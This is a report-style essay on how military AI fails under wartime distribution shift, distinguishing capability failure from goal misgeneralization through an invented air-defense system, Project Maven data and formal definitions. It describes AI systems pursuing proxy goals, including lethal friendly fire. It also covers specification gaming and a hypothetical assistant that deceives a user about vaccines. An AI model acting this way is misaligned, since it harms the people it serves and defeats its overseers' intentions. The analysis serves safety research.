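# Capability failure and goal misgeneralization in military AI under wartime conditions

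## Lacking the skill and pursuing the wrong goal

A machine-learning system that does harm in unfamiliar conditions may have failed in one of two ways. In a *capability failure*, it lacks the perception, knowledge or control that the task demands. In *goal misgeneralization*, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The distinction comes from AI safety research and matters for military AI because a weapon trained in peacetime may first meet unfamiliar conditions in combat, where errors can kill people.

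Both failures come from training. Developers train a machine-learning system rather than writing a rule for each of its decisions. They choose a way to score the system's output, run the system on many examples, and let a training procedure adjust its internal settings until the score is high. In reinforcement learning, which produced many of the published cases of goal misgeneralization, the score is called a *reward*. The system acts in a real or simulated environment, gains points for some results and loses them for others, and training strengthens the behavior that earned points.

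*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that two versions of a system can do equally well on the training examples and still act differently on new ones. Which version training produces depends on the tendencies of the learning method and on chance, such as the random settings from which training began. The difference stays invisible until the examples change. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a systematic change between the inputs used in training and testing and those encountered in real use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes such shifts as very widely documented and as the mechanism underlying goal misgeneralization.

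Shah and colleagues define a system's goals without assuming that it has desires. They say a system has a goal if its behavior in some setting amounts to doing a particular task well, and is capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. A system's "belief" is likewise only its internal estimate of what is in front of it.

Researchers produced both failures in one simulated agent. Its task was to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, a partner bot visited them in the correct order, so the agent could score well by following it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, its capabilities failed and it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left the view alone but introduced a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent pursued the wrong goal. It steered competently past obstacles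 to follow the partner and accumulated penalties, even though its observations included its own past reward. It scored much worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have ended near zero.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to formalize the distinction between capability failure and goal misgeneralization, and they criticized earlier work on unfamiliar conditions for largely failing to make it. A system far from its training won't necessarily behave erratically, so goal misgeneralization may not be rare. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that maze-running agents had largely consistent preferences between objects, even in pairings that never appeared in training.

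### An invented example

In an invented case that serves as a running example, a developer trains an air-defense system to engage hostile aircraft. Radar gives an aircraft's distance, direction and speed, but doesn't show which side it belongs to. For that, armed forces rely on identification friend or foe, in which a radio signal challenges the aircraft and a friendly one replies through its transponder with a prearranged code. An aircraft whose reply fails may be classified as unknown, according to the VTC News article *Máy bay của Không quân Mỹ nhận dạng nhau thế nào?*.

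In the developer's trials, every hostile aircraft was silent and every friendly one replied. The scoring correctly gave points for destroying hostile aircraft and took points away for hitting friendly ones. Pursuing the intended goal, "engage hostile aircraft", therefore earned exactly as many points as pursuing "engage silent aircraft". The second is a *proxy goal*, which scores as well as the intended goal in training but leads to different actions elsewhere.

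| Aircraft | Present in trials? | "Engage hostile aircraft" | "Engage silent aircraft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, silent | Yes | Fire | Fire |
| Friendly, replies | Yes | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Friendly, silent | Never | Hold fire | Fire |
| Hostile, replies with a copied code | Never | Fire | Hold fire |

Then, in wartime, a friendly aircraft's transponder breaks, and the system shoots the aircraft down. This outcome is plausible. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) lists American fighters lost to friendly fire in 2024 and 2026, though it does not mention AI. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that an official investigation attributed the 2024 loss to rushed training and failed equipment.

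*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a shift "proxy-distinguishing" when the true goal and the proxy agree in most training situations but conflict in most situations the system meets in use. The shift in the air-defense case is milder, since most aircraft in the war presumably still match those in the trials, but when the system fires missiles, a few exceptions are enough to cause serious harm.

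The system may have fired because its tracking or guidance failed. For example, it may have correctly chosen a hostile aircraft as its target, but then two radar tracks crossed and the missile followed the wrong one.

Or the system may have wrongly estimated that the aircraft was hostile. Only enemy aircraft had been silent in the trials, and the system kept treating silence as a sign of an enemy in a war where that inference no longer held. This would be a *false-belief error*, because the system was pursuing the intended goal and would have held fire if it had correctly identified the aircraft's side.

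Or the system's goal may have been to target silent aircraft all along. In that case, which side the aircraft was on played no part in the decision, so estimating this correctly would not have changed it.

A loss of tracking and a false belief are both capability failures, because in each the system lacked something it needed to do what its designers intended. Only the pursuit of silent aircraft is goal misgeneralization, and Shah and colleagues use that term only where the system was capable of the intended goal in the new setting. So the system must have had another way to recognize the aircraft as friendly, perhaps from its flight path or from a position report over a data link. If a dead transponder left it unable to tell friend from enemy, they would count the shoot-down as a capability failure.

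The false belief and the proxy goal are easy to confuse because they come from the same trials and lead to the same well-executed interception of the same aircraft. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) illustrates goal misgeneralization with a surveillance drone, programmed to track enemy movements, that starts tracking humanitarian aid convoys and "interpreting them as 'suspicious.'" But the drone could just as well be pursuing the right goal on a false belief about the convoys, and the scenario doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

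Hadshar makes the general point that the two failures are often hard to tell apart in practice, because pursuing a wrong goal can look like a lack of skill. The example is a medical system that learned from its training images to classify a tumor as malignant if there was a ruler beside it. The system fails to predict malignancy on more varied images, either because it is bad at judging tumors or, on another description, because it is detecting rulers and does that well.

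### Flawed scores and harmful orders

Two other kinds of harm resemble goal misgeneralization but differ from it. One is *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well on a badly written training objective. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization by comparing three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is the scoring they wrote down, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behavior. A gap between the ideal and design objectives produces specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives produces goal misgeneralization.

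Suppose the developer's scoring software had not recorded which side each aircraft was on and had given a point for every silent aircraft destroyed. A system that went on to shoot down silent friendly aircraft would be doing what the scoring rewarded, and a careful reader of the scoring code could find the mistake before any war. In the example above, that reader would find nothing wrong, because the code did penalize hitting a friendly aircraft. But no trial included a silent friendly aircraft, so the penalty never counted against the proxy goal. Similarly, in a much-cited laboratory case, an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned instead to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

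A later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes specification gaming, where the specification is flawed, from goal misgeneralization, where it may be only incomplete. A single system may have both problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this combination, in which the designers state the goal imperfectly and what the system learns then also generalizes badly.

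Obedience to a bad order can also be mistaken for goal misgeneralization. If a commander orders the battery to treat every aircraft in a sector as hostile, and the system correctly does so and destroys a friendly one, the fault lies with the order, because the system had the skills it needed and pursued the goal it was given. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between two ways people could lose control of AI. Someone may design or instruct a system to undermine control, or the system may be misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Fixing misalignment doesn't prevent bad orders and may even make them more dangerous, since *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that highly general AI aligned with people's goals would create a substantial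 risk of catastrophic misuse by those people.

All these categories presuppose that someone decided beforehand what the system was supposed to do. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. If people work out the intention only after the event, they can call almost any harm "unintended". Großmann's comparison is with negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Applying that standard to the air-defense system requires a document, dated before the shoot-down, that covers silent aircraft. If the document instructed the system to fire on them, the proxy goal would have been the intended goal, and a bad policy would have caused the pilot's death.

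### Why the remedies differ

Whoever repairs the system needs to know which of the three explanations is correct, though the difference may not matter to the pilot's family. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why with a system that plans using two learned models. A world model predicts what will follow from each possible action, and a reward model rates the predicted results. The system picks the plan with the best rating. Improving the world model will probably reduce capability failures, because its predictions become more accurate. But if the reward model is skewed, better predictions help the system reach the wrong results more reliably. Measures that usually improve behavior in new conditions may then be, in their words, "ineffective or harmful".

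In the air defense example, the army responds to the shoot-down by buying a better radar and better tracking software. If the missile had followed the wrong track, this is the right purchase. If the system had misjudged which side the aircraft was on, the new equipment helps to the extent that it provides evidence of identity besides the transponder. If the system had learned to target aircraft with silent transponders, the upgrade makes it hit silent friendly aircraft more often and from farther away.

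General advice on repairs is similar. Shah and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, sort AI risks by the measures that would reduce them. For "mistakes", where a system causes harm without knowing it, they list improving the system's capabilities, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions with a separate safeguard, and deploying it in stages. They separate mistakes from misalignment somewhat differently from how this report separates the two failures. They count harm as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, so a learned habit of reading silence as hostility would probably qualify. For a weapon, it seems more useful to treat false beliefs as capability failures, since correct information would have prevented the shot.

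Shah and colleagues (2022) propose countering a misgeneralized goal with more varied training, so that the intended goal and the proxy no longer earn the same score. Here that means trials with silent friendly aircraft. But developers must think of the relevant variation beforehand, and a developer who had thought of broken transponders would likely have included them the first time. Shah and colleagues also propose keeping every version of the system that fits the training data and letting a human decide when the versions disagree. A version that engages hostile aircraft and one that engages silent aircraft would disagree about the friendly plane, provided the former recognized it as friendly, and an operator would then decide. They concede that such a system may be too cautious if it requires all versions to agree, which is a serious drawback when a missile is minutes away.

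The remedies partly overlap. Trials with silent friendly aircraft would also help a system that has the right goal but falsely believes that silence is strong evidence of hostility. They would not fix crossed radar tracks. Retraining a system that only had poor tracking wastes time and leaves the fault in place, but upgrading a system with a wrong goal is a worse mistake because it can make the system more dangerous.

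Recent tests of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer, give little reason to expect that systems will stop pursuing the wrong goal as they become more skilled. *No More, No Less* (2026) measured how well agents could do a task (capability) and how closely they kept to the task they had been given (alignment) in environments that contained both useful cues and distracting instructions. The two scores were only weakly linked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most capable model tested but had a comparatively low alignment score, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had an alignment score much closer to its capability score. These agents typed commands and did not control weapons, and many of their lapses consisted of obeying too many instructions, so the result is only a caution for weapons.

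Researchers can partly sort failures by type when they have a detailed record of each one. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed episodes from twelve models. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required, for example by replacing a documented rule with its own. In another 24, the agent's behavior collapsed. Small open models tended to collapse before any question about their aims could arise. These categories don't fully fit the air-defense case, because mishandled evidence can indicate a false belief as easily as a wrong goal.

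An observer in a war has far less evidence: a launch, a radar plot if someone kept it, a wreck, and a transponder that did not answer. A lost track, a false belief or the pursuit of silent aircraft could each explain this evidence, so the observer may not be able to tell which explanation is true.

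## How war changes what an AI system sees

The trials in the air-defense example included no silent friendly aircraft because they took place in peacetime, when nobody was shooting at the aircraft and crews could repair a broken transponder before the next flight. Shah and colleagues call conditions that never vary during training "fixed" features. Their examples include the absence of a major world war, cheap clean water in developed countries, and the fact that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones.

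A learned goal can depend, without anyone noticing, on a feature of the environment that stayed fixed during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends in restaurants, so an assistant that booked restaurants would have behaved the same as one that arranged whatever she preferred. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, but the assistant still urges her to go to a restaurant and gives her false information about vaccines to persuade her. It has correct information about what she prefers, so a false belief does not explain the error.

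War changes many normally fixed features at once. Shah and colleagues point out that developers often miss the relevant variation even in a fairly simple task like image classification. A military exercise can include smoke or a dead transponder, but not a weapon that the enemy has kept secret.

Testing can make the problem worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained in many climates but tested only in temperate Europe. If developers adjust it after each test, it becomes more and more closely fitted to European conditions and may get worse in other places its training covered.

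Nobody knows how often a change in a previously fixed feature leads to a wrong goal rather than incompetence. Shah and colleagues proposed measuring this, but they concede that their own cases provide little evidence of how often it happens, since they designed many of them to produce goal misgeneralization.

### Changed appearance

A missile launcher produces a different image in fog, in snow or from directly overhead, though the object is the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for any given input unchanged.

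In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of this kind. As Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recognizer first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. The recognizer was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

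The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the poor performance. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That is probably correct, but unsuitable training data can cause either a capability failure or a wrong goal, and the recognizer's high confidence is consistent with both. If it had never learned how missiles look from above, it could still be confident because nothing in its training marked such views as difficult. It would also be confident if it had learned to find something else, such as the long shadow beside a launcher, and found a similar shadow.

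More is public about Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Maven's recognition models, which label objects in images, from Maven Smart System, the software that displays those labels beside other intelligence and lets staff order strikes. The accuracy figures below are for the recognition models.

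In Somalia, where the team first used Maven, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on the program. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that the success rate of early models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

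The same thing happened in Ukraine in 2022. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms failed to recognize tanks, or anything in snow, and that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. American staff gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the algorithms. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that some of this retraining happened overnight. Scores began to recover, but Manson stresses that the work took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

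The most widely quoted figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are now out of date. CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but that assessment measured productivity. In it, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one that had used more than 2,000. A platform can save that much labor without recognizing objects more accurately.

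Manson's 2026 account of recognition is mixed. After a large effort from 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, an algorithm recognized a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Users were still disappointed with its overall accuracy, and on a boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking. Comparisons with people, including the 84% figure, are also less reliable than they appear, because the Maven team struggled to establish how accurate humans were. The software was clearly better than people at some tasks. In one test on recorded video, it found a shepherd walking into a strike zone in under a second, while an analyst had needed 40 seconds.

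### Weather in the Air Force's planning trials

Weather also matters to software that only makes plans. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called DASH, in which companies build AI planning tools and military staff compare their results with those of human teams. In the second trial, that July, the tools had to match weapons and aircraft to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes.

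Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, an officer on the program, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds, which can block the sensor's view. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) still rated the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both statements can be true because human planners also make mistakes.

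Claude attributed the errors to the two-week schedule, which gave developers too little time to build in every relevant factor. If that is right, the tools lacked knowledge that the task required, and the errors were capability failures. But a tool would have produced the same plan if it had the forecast and ignored it because its scoring had rewarded only matching weapon to target.

The third trial, in September 2025, had a much better headline result. According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official military account, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans that people made. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organizers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and used unclassified substitutes for real performance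 data. The company behind the best tool had also removed part of the distribution shift by hand, by cleaning up the spreadsheets and translating the written briefings into a form its software could use.

The third trial also did not really test whether the tools had learned to deal with cloud. According to DVIDS, the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects, for example by declaring an airfield closed.

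Reports on later rounds include less about errors. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, which identified objects, matched weapons to them and then wrote plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop that decisions were significantly faster and that analysis of the data was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Linking the tools makes recognition errors more serious, because a wrong label at the start can lead to an otherwise sound plan against the wrong object. In a further round, reported in September 2026, the rules of engagement changed while the scenario was running, according to Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which gives no error rate.

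### Changed frequencies

War also changes how often each kind of object appears, even if every object looks as it did in training. Statisticians call this label shift. When an enemy hides its real launchers and puts out decoys, a recognizer's launcher detections become much less reliable, even though its ability to tell launchers from decoys hasn't changed.

Suppose a recognizer raises an alarm for 90% of real launchers and 10% of decoys. If *p* is the share of objects that are real, the share of alarms that are correct is

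0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

In trials with 100 launchers and 100 decoys, the share of launchers among the objects, *p*, is 0.5, and 90% of the recognizer's alarms are correct. In a war with 10 exposed launchers and 190 decoys, *p* is 0.05. The recognizer then raises 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so only about a third are correct.

Empty ground has a similar effect, because searching a wide area gives a system many chances to be wrong. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometer long after its introduction in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 27 square kilometers would produce about 270 false detections. That is close to the number of targets American staff passed to Ukraine with Maven's help on their busiest day, which Kraus puts at 267.

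These are capability failures, but trials with too few decoys can also hide a wrong goal. If the trials contain almost none, a system that destroys everything shaped like a launcher scores nearly as well as one that destroys only real launchers. In war, the first system might detect that a decoy's engine is cold and fire anyway.

### Changed meaning

Concept shift occurs when an object looks the same and turns up just as often, but the correct response to it has changed. A building can change use without changing its outline, as a school in Minab, Iran, had done before a US missile struck it in 2026. A change in the rules of engagement changes the correct response to every object it covers, so an aircraft that an air-defense battery could lawfully engage in the morning may be off limits by the afternoon.

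Planners sometimes rely on war to change what a detection means. In the conversation with Bateman, Manson reports an argument that in a possible war in the western Pacific, American forces could treat nearly everything left in an area of sea as hostile once commercial ships had had time to leave. An algorithm that detected ships without identifying them would then be good enough. This uses the detection of any ship as a substitute for the detection of an enemy ship, which works only while no one else is in the area. Manson notes that the United States would have to be careful of its own vessels. A commercial crew stranded by engine failure would be in the same danger as the friendly pilot with the broken transponder.

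If a weapon followed this substitute and sank a fishing boat, the cause would be a bad order rather than goal misgeneralization, because people would have chosen the substitute openly.

### Changes the system causes itself

A system's success can also make its surroundings less like those it was trained in. Shah and colleagues show this in a simple game. An agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. They trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. When they let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

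The agent had created a world without monsters, which it had rarely encountered in training. Agents trained on 100-step games had encountered that world, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200-step games.

The air-defense system could do something similar. In the first week of the war, nearly every silent aircraft is hostile. By the third week, the system has destroyed most of the enemy's air force, and most of the silent aircraft still flying are friendly ones with battle damage. If the system keeps firing at silent aircraft, its goal may be to destroy them whether or not they are hostile, or it may still be classifying them as hostile based on a pattern that its own success has made out of date.

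Strikes also leave wrecks. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's algorithms in Ukraine could not tell when a tank had lost its turret, so they were no use for checking whether a strike had worked. A planning tool that relied on them might assign a second missile to a tank that the first had already destroyed. Shah and colleagues worry about a similar problem on a larger scale. A few AI systems could fail when something that had been constant changes, and their failures could push the world further from what other systems were trained on.

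### An enemy who adapts

Unlike snow, an enemy studies a target recognition system for weak points. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is a practitioner's estimate, not a test result. He thinks automatic targeting is effective in massive offensives, where targets are not camouflaged, which suggests that camouflage accounts for much of the shortfall.

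Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. Many Ukrainian drones now trail a fiber-optic cable instead, but planners don't expect cables to work in a war over Taiwan, and Manson describes this as the main argument for drones that choose targets themselves. Jamming can therefore leave the targeting decision to onboard software instead of a human. Manson reports that automatic target recognition on such drones has not been successful so far.

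An enemy can cause either kind of failure, sometimes with the same tactic. For example, it might jam the transponder replies of friendly aircraft. If the air-defense system then has no way to recognize those aircraft, the jamming has caused a capability failure. If the system can still recognize them but targets them because it receives no reply, the jamming has exposed goal misgeneralization.

The enemy could also copy the friendly reply code and fly its own aircraft through. A system with the intended goal would hold fire because it misidentifies the aircraft as friendly, while one that learned to target aircraft that don't reply would hold fire because these do. Once the enemy sees that the trick worked, it can use it again without knowing which failure it is exploiting.

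An adaptive enemy is worse than an equally large shift in conditions that happens by chance. If a proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different actions in only one situation out of a thousand, ordinary use will rarely reveal the difference, and a developer may reasonably judge the risk to be small. An enemy that finds that situation can produce it every day. After the developer retrains the system, the enemy can look for another.

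### What accuracy figures leave out

The published figures measure different things. The Somali figure is the share of Maven's detections that were wrong, while Matviyuk's estimate concerns the share of targets a system finds. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One that flags every object in sight will find every target, but most of its detections will be wrong. The 97% from the third planning trial concerns plans, not recognition.

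Even a clear accuracy figure would not identify the kind of failure. Suppose the air-defense system makes 100 decisions in the war, gets 95 right, and shoots down friendly aircraft in the other five. Its accuracy is 95% whether the cause was lost tracks, a false belief or a proxy goal. The figure also does not separate mistakes the system would repeat every time from mistakes that vary between attempts.

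Maven's recovery in Ukraine is ambiguous in the same way. New images could have taught the algorithms what tanks look like in snow, or they could have broken an association with some other feature of the desert scenes, and scores would have risen in either case.

The Department of War reports that 70% of one tool's recommendations in the second planning trial were valid and that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. More than two-thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations therefore had one correctable cause, which could not be inferred from the 70% figure alone.

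## Formal definitions of the two failures

The two main formal definitions of goal misgeneralization both start from a low score in new conditions. An incompetent system also scores badly, so each definition must also rule out incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares how well a goal and a fixed rule explain the system's behavior. Shah and colleagues check whether a little extra training would enable the system to do the intended task. The definitions give the same result in simple cases but can differ on the friendly aircraft with the broken transponder.

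### Explaining a path by a goal or by a rule

The first definition builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). An observer can always describe a system either as an *agent*, by what it is trying to achieve, or as a *device*, by a rule that links inputs to outputs, but one description is often much simpler. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path curves and a goal of reaching the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

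Suppose an observer records a path τ (the Greek letter tau), meaning the sequence of positions a system passed through and the moves it made. The observer first works out how probable that path would be for an agent. Since nobody knows which reward the agent is pursuing, the calculation is a weighted sum over many candidates:

P(τ | agent) = Σ_R w(R) × P(τ | R)

Here R is a possible reward, such as one point for reaching a particular square. The weight w(R) is how plausible the observer finds R before seeing the path, and the weights add up to 1. P(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ. Σ_R means the sum over every R on the list.

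The observer then does the same for devices:

P(τ | device) = Σ_d v(d) × P(τ | d)

Here d is a fixed rule, such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead", v(d) is the rule's weight before the observer sees the path τ, and P(τ | d) is the probability that a system following the rule takes that path.

Langosco and colleagues define a failure as goal misgeneralization if the system's reward in the new environment is low and P(τ | agent) is greater than P(τ | device), on average, over the paths the system takes there. If the reward is low and P(τ | device) is greater on average, the failure is one of capability.

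To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent picks a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε (epsilon), and they average the path's probability over all values of ε from 0 to 1. With four possible moves and one best move at each step, a path of ten best moves has a probability of 1/11. If only five of the ten moves are best, the probability falls to about 1 in 674,000. Choosing every move at random would produce the same path with a probability of about 1 in 1,049,000, so the goal explains this path only slightly better than random choice does.

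### The gridworld table

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition in a gridworld, a simulated map of 20 by 20 squares. They generated the paths with a script instead of training a system, so they knew the right answer for each. Every accessible square was a possible goal with equal weight. A device could respond only to the kind of square directly ahead of it.

There are four types of path. A "familiar" path takes the shortest route to a goal that is in the same place as in training. A "goal misgeneralization" path takes the shortest route to the goal's old location after the goal has moved. A "capability failure" path starts from an unfamiliar square and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses a memorized route, which it then follows. A "robust" path takes the shortest route to the goal wherever the goal is.

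| Path | −ln P(τ \| agent) | −ln P(τ \| device) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The two middle columns give negative natural logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation. The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If the observer considers agents and devices equally likely at the outset, then

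P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / [P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device)] = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

where A is the number in the agent column, D is the number in the device column, and e is about 2.718.

For the goal misgeneralization path, A − D is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9. Since e^(−15.9) is about 0.00000012, the probability of "agent" is less than 1 by about that amount, and the paper's figure is 0.9999. For the capability failure, A − D is 72 − 69 = 3, and e^3 is about 20.1, so the probability is 1/(1 + 20.1), or about 0.047, not the printed 0.0674. Rounding can explain this, because a difference of about 2.63 between A and D gives 0.0674, and two numbers that far apart can round to 72 and 69.

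For the capability failure, the device explanation did better than the agent explanation, but neither predicted the moves well. A sequence of fifty random moves in four directions has a probability of (1/4)^50, and the negative natural logarithm of that is 69.3. The device explanation did about as well as guessing each move at random, and the agent explanation did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for a random walk of 100 steps, where the probability of "agent" was 0.08 and neither explanation fit well.

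The comparison detects only purposeful behavior, so the robust path scores as high as the misgeneralizing one. The low reward is needed to show that something went wrong.

The two conditions together can still misclassify a clumsy system. In one path that Orseau and colleagues tested, the system took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The agent explanation still scored clearly better, at 72.04 to 83.53 (lower is better). If the blue balloon had been the intended goal and 66 steps had been too slow to earn the reward, the formal definition would have counted this as goal misgeneralization, even though the system was heading for the right balloon.

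Langosco and colleagues avoid this in their verbal definition, which says that the system must appear to pursue a *different* reward. An observer can check this with a third formula:

P(R | τ, agent) ∝ w(R) × P(τ | R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula ranks the candidate rewards by their starting weights and how well they explain the path. If the intended reward ranks highest, the system probably had the right goal and lacked skill.

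The paper concedes that useful weights for the rewards are generally hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments. It also says that systems of several agents don't fit the framework naturally. An air-defense network with several batteries and human operators would have all three problems.

### What brief tuning would reveal

Shah and colleagues set three conditions for goal misgeneralization in a new setting: the system could do the intended task there after brief tuning, its behavior without tuning doesn't fit the intended goal, and that behavior does fit some other goal. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's instructions or training a system on a few extra examples, and it counts as brief if it is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. They call this account of capability provisional.

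Their simplest example is an assistant that books flights for a woman named Alice. It rates each flight using three weights, one each for cost, stops and night travel. Alice dislikes all three, so her weights are −1, −5 and −3. From her past bookings, the assistant learns the weights 1, −5 and 2, which also fit those bookings but favor expensive night flights. Someone could fix the assistant by changing its weights, so it has the capability to book what Alice wants, and its bad booking is goal misgeneralization.

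No choice of the three numbers would make the assistant look for the fewest *daytime* flights, because none of them covers daytime flights. If Alice had wanted this, the assistant's failure would have been a capability failure. The example is unusually clear because anyone can read and change the three numbers. With a large neural network, people have to decide how much retraining still counts as brief.

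The third condition also needs a limit, because any behavior fits some goal if the goal can be anything. For example, the behavior of the agent that got stuck when researchers flipped its view perfectly fits the goal of staying near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues therefore look for a "non-trivial" task that the system does almost as well as possible, but they don't say what makes a task non-trivial. In the agent-or-device comparison, an observer can instead give strange goals very low weights. Choosing those weights also takes judgment, but the observer at least states it in numbers.

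*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition that needs neither devices nor tuning. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it is optimal for the intended objective in training but, in new conditions, is optimal for another objective and does very badly on the intended one. This definition is precise but strict, since few real systems are exactly optimal for any objective.

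### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose the air-defense system intercepts the silent friendly aircraft, and nothing in its radar data or other inputs could have shown that the aircraft was friendly. The reward is low and the interception is purposeful, so the agent-or-device comparison indicates goal misgeneralization. But Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, since brief tuning can't give the system information that its inputs lack.

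Their answer seems better for a weapon, because the remedy is a new sensor or data link. Under the definition from Friedl and colleagues, the answer would depend on the other silent aircraft in the war. They compare a system with the best policy that uses only the information the system receives. If most silent aircraft are still hostile, that policy might also be to fire, and the shoot-down would not count as goal misgeneralization. If most are now friendly, the best policy would probably be to hold fire, so the shoot-down could count.

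The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose the AI decides only whether to fire, and conventional guidance software does the rest. "Fire if there is no reply" is much like the thermostat's rule. It predicts the same decisions as "earn a point for each silent aircraft destroyed" and is about as simple, so neither the device description nor the agent description is clearly better. If brief tuning would make the system use other evidence of identity, Shah and colleagues would still call the error goal misgeneralization.

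| Behavior toward silent friendly aircraft | Agent-or-device comparison | Brief-tuning test |
|---|---|---|
| Loses track of them and fires erratically | Capability failure | Capability failure |
| Intercepts them reliably, though its sensors could show they are friendly | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization, if tuning works |
| Intercepts them reliably, and its sensors could not show they are friendly | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure |
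| Makes a single decision to fire, though its sensors could show they are friendly | No clear answer | Goal misgeneralization, if tuning works |

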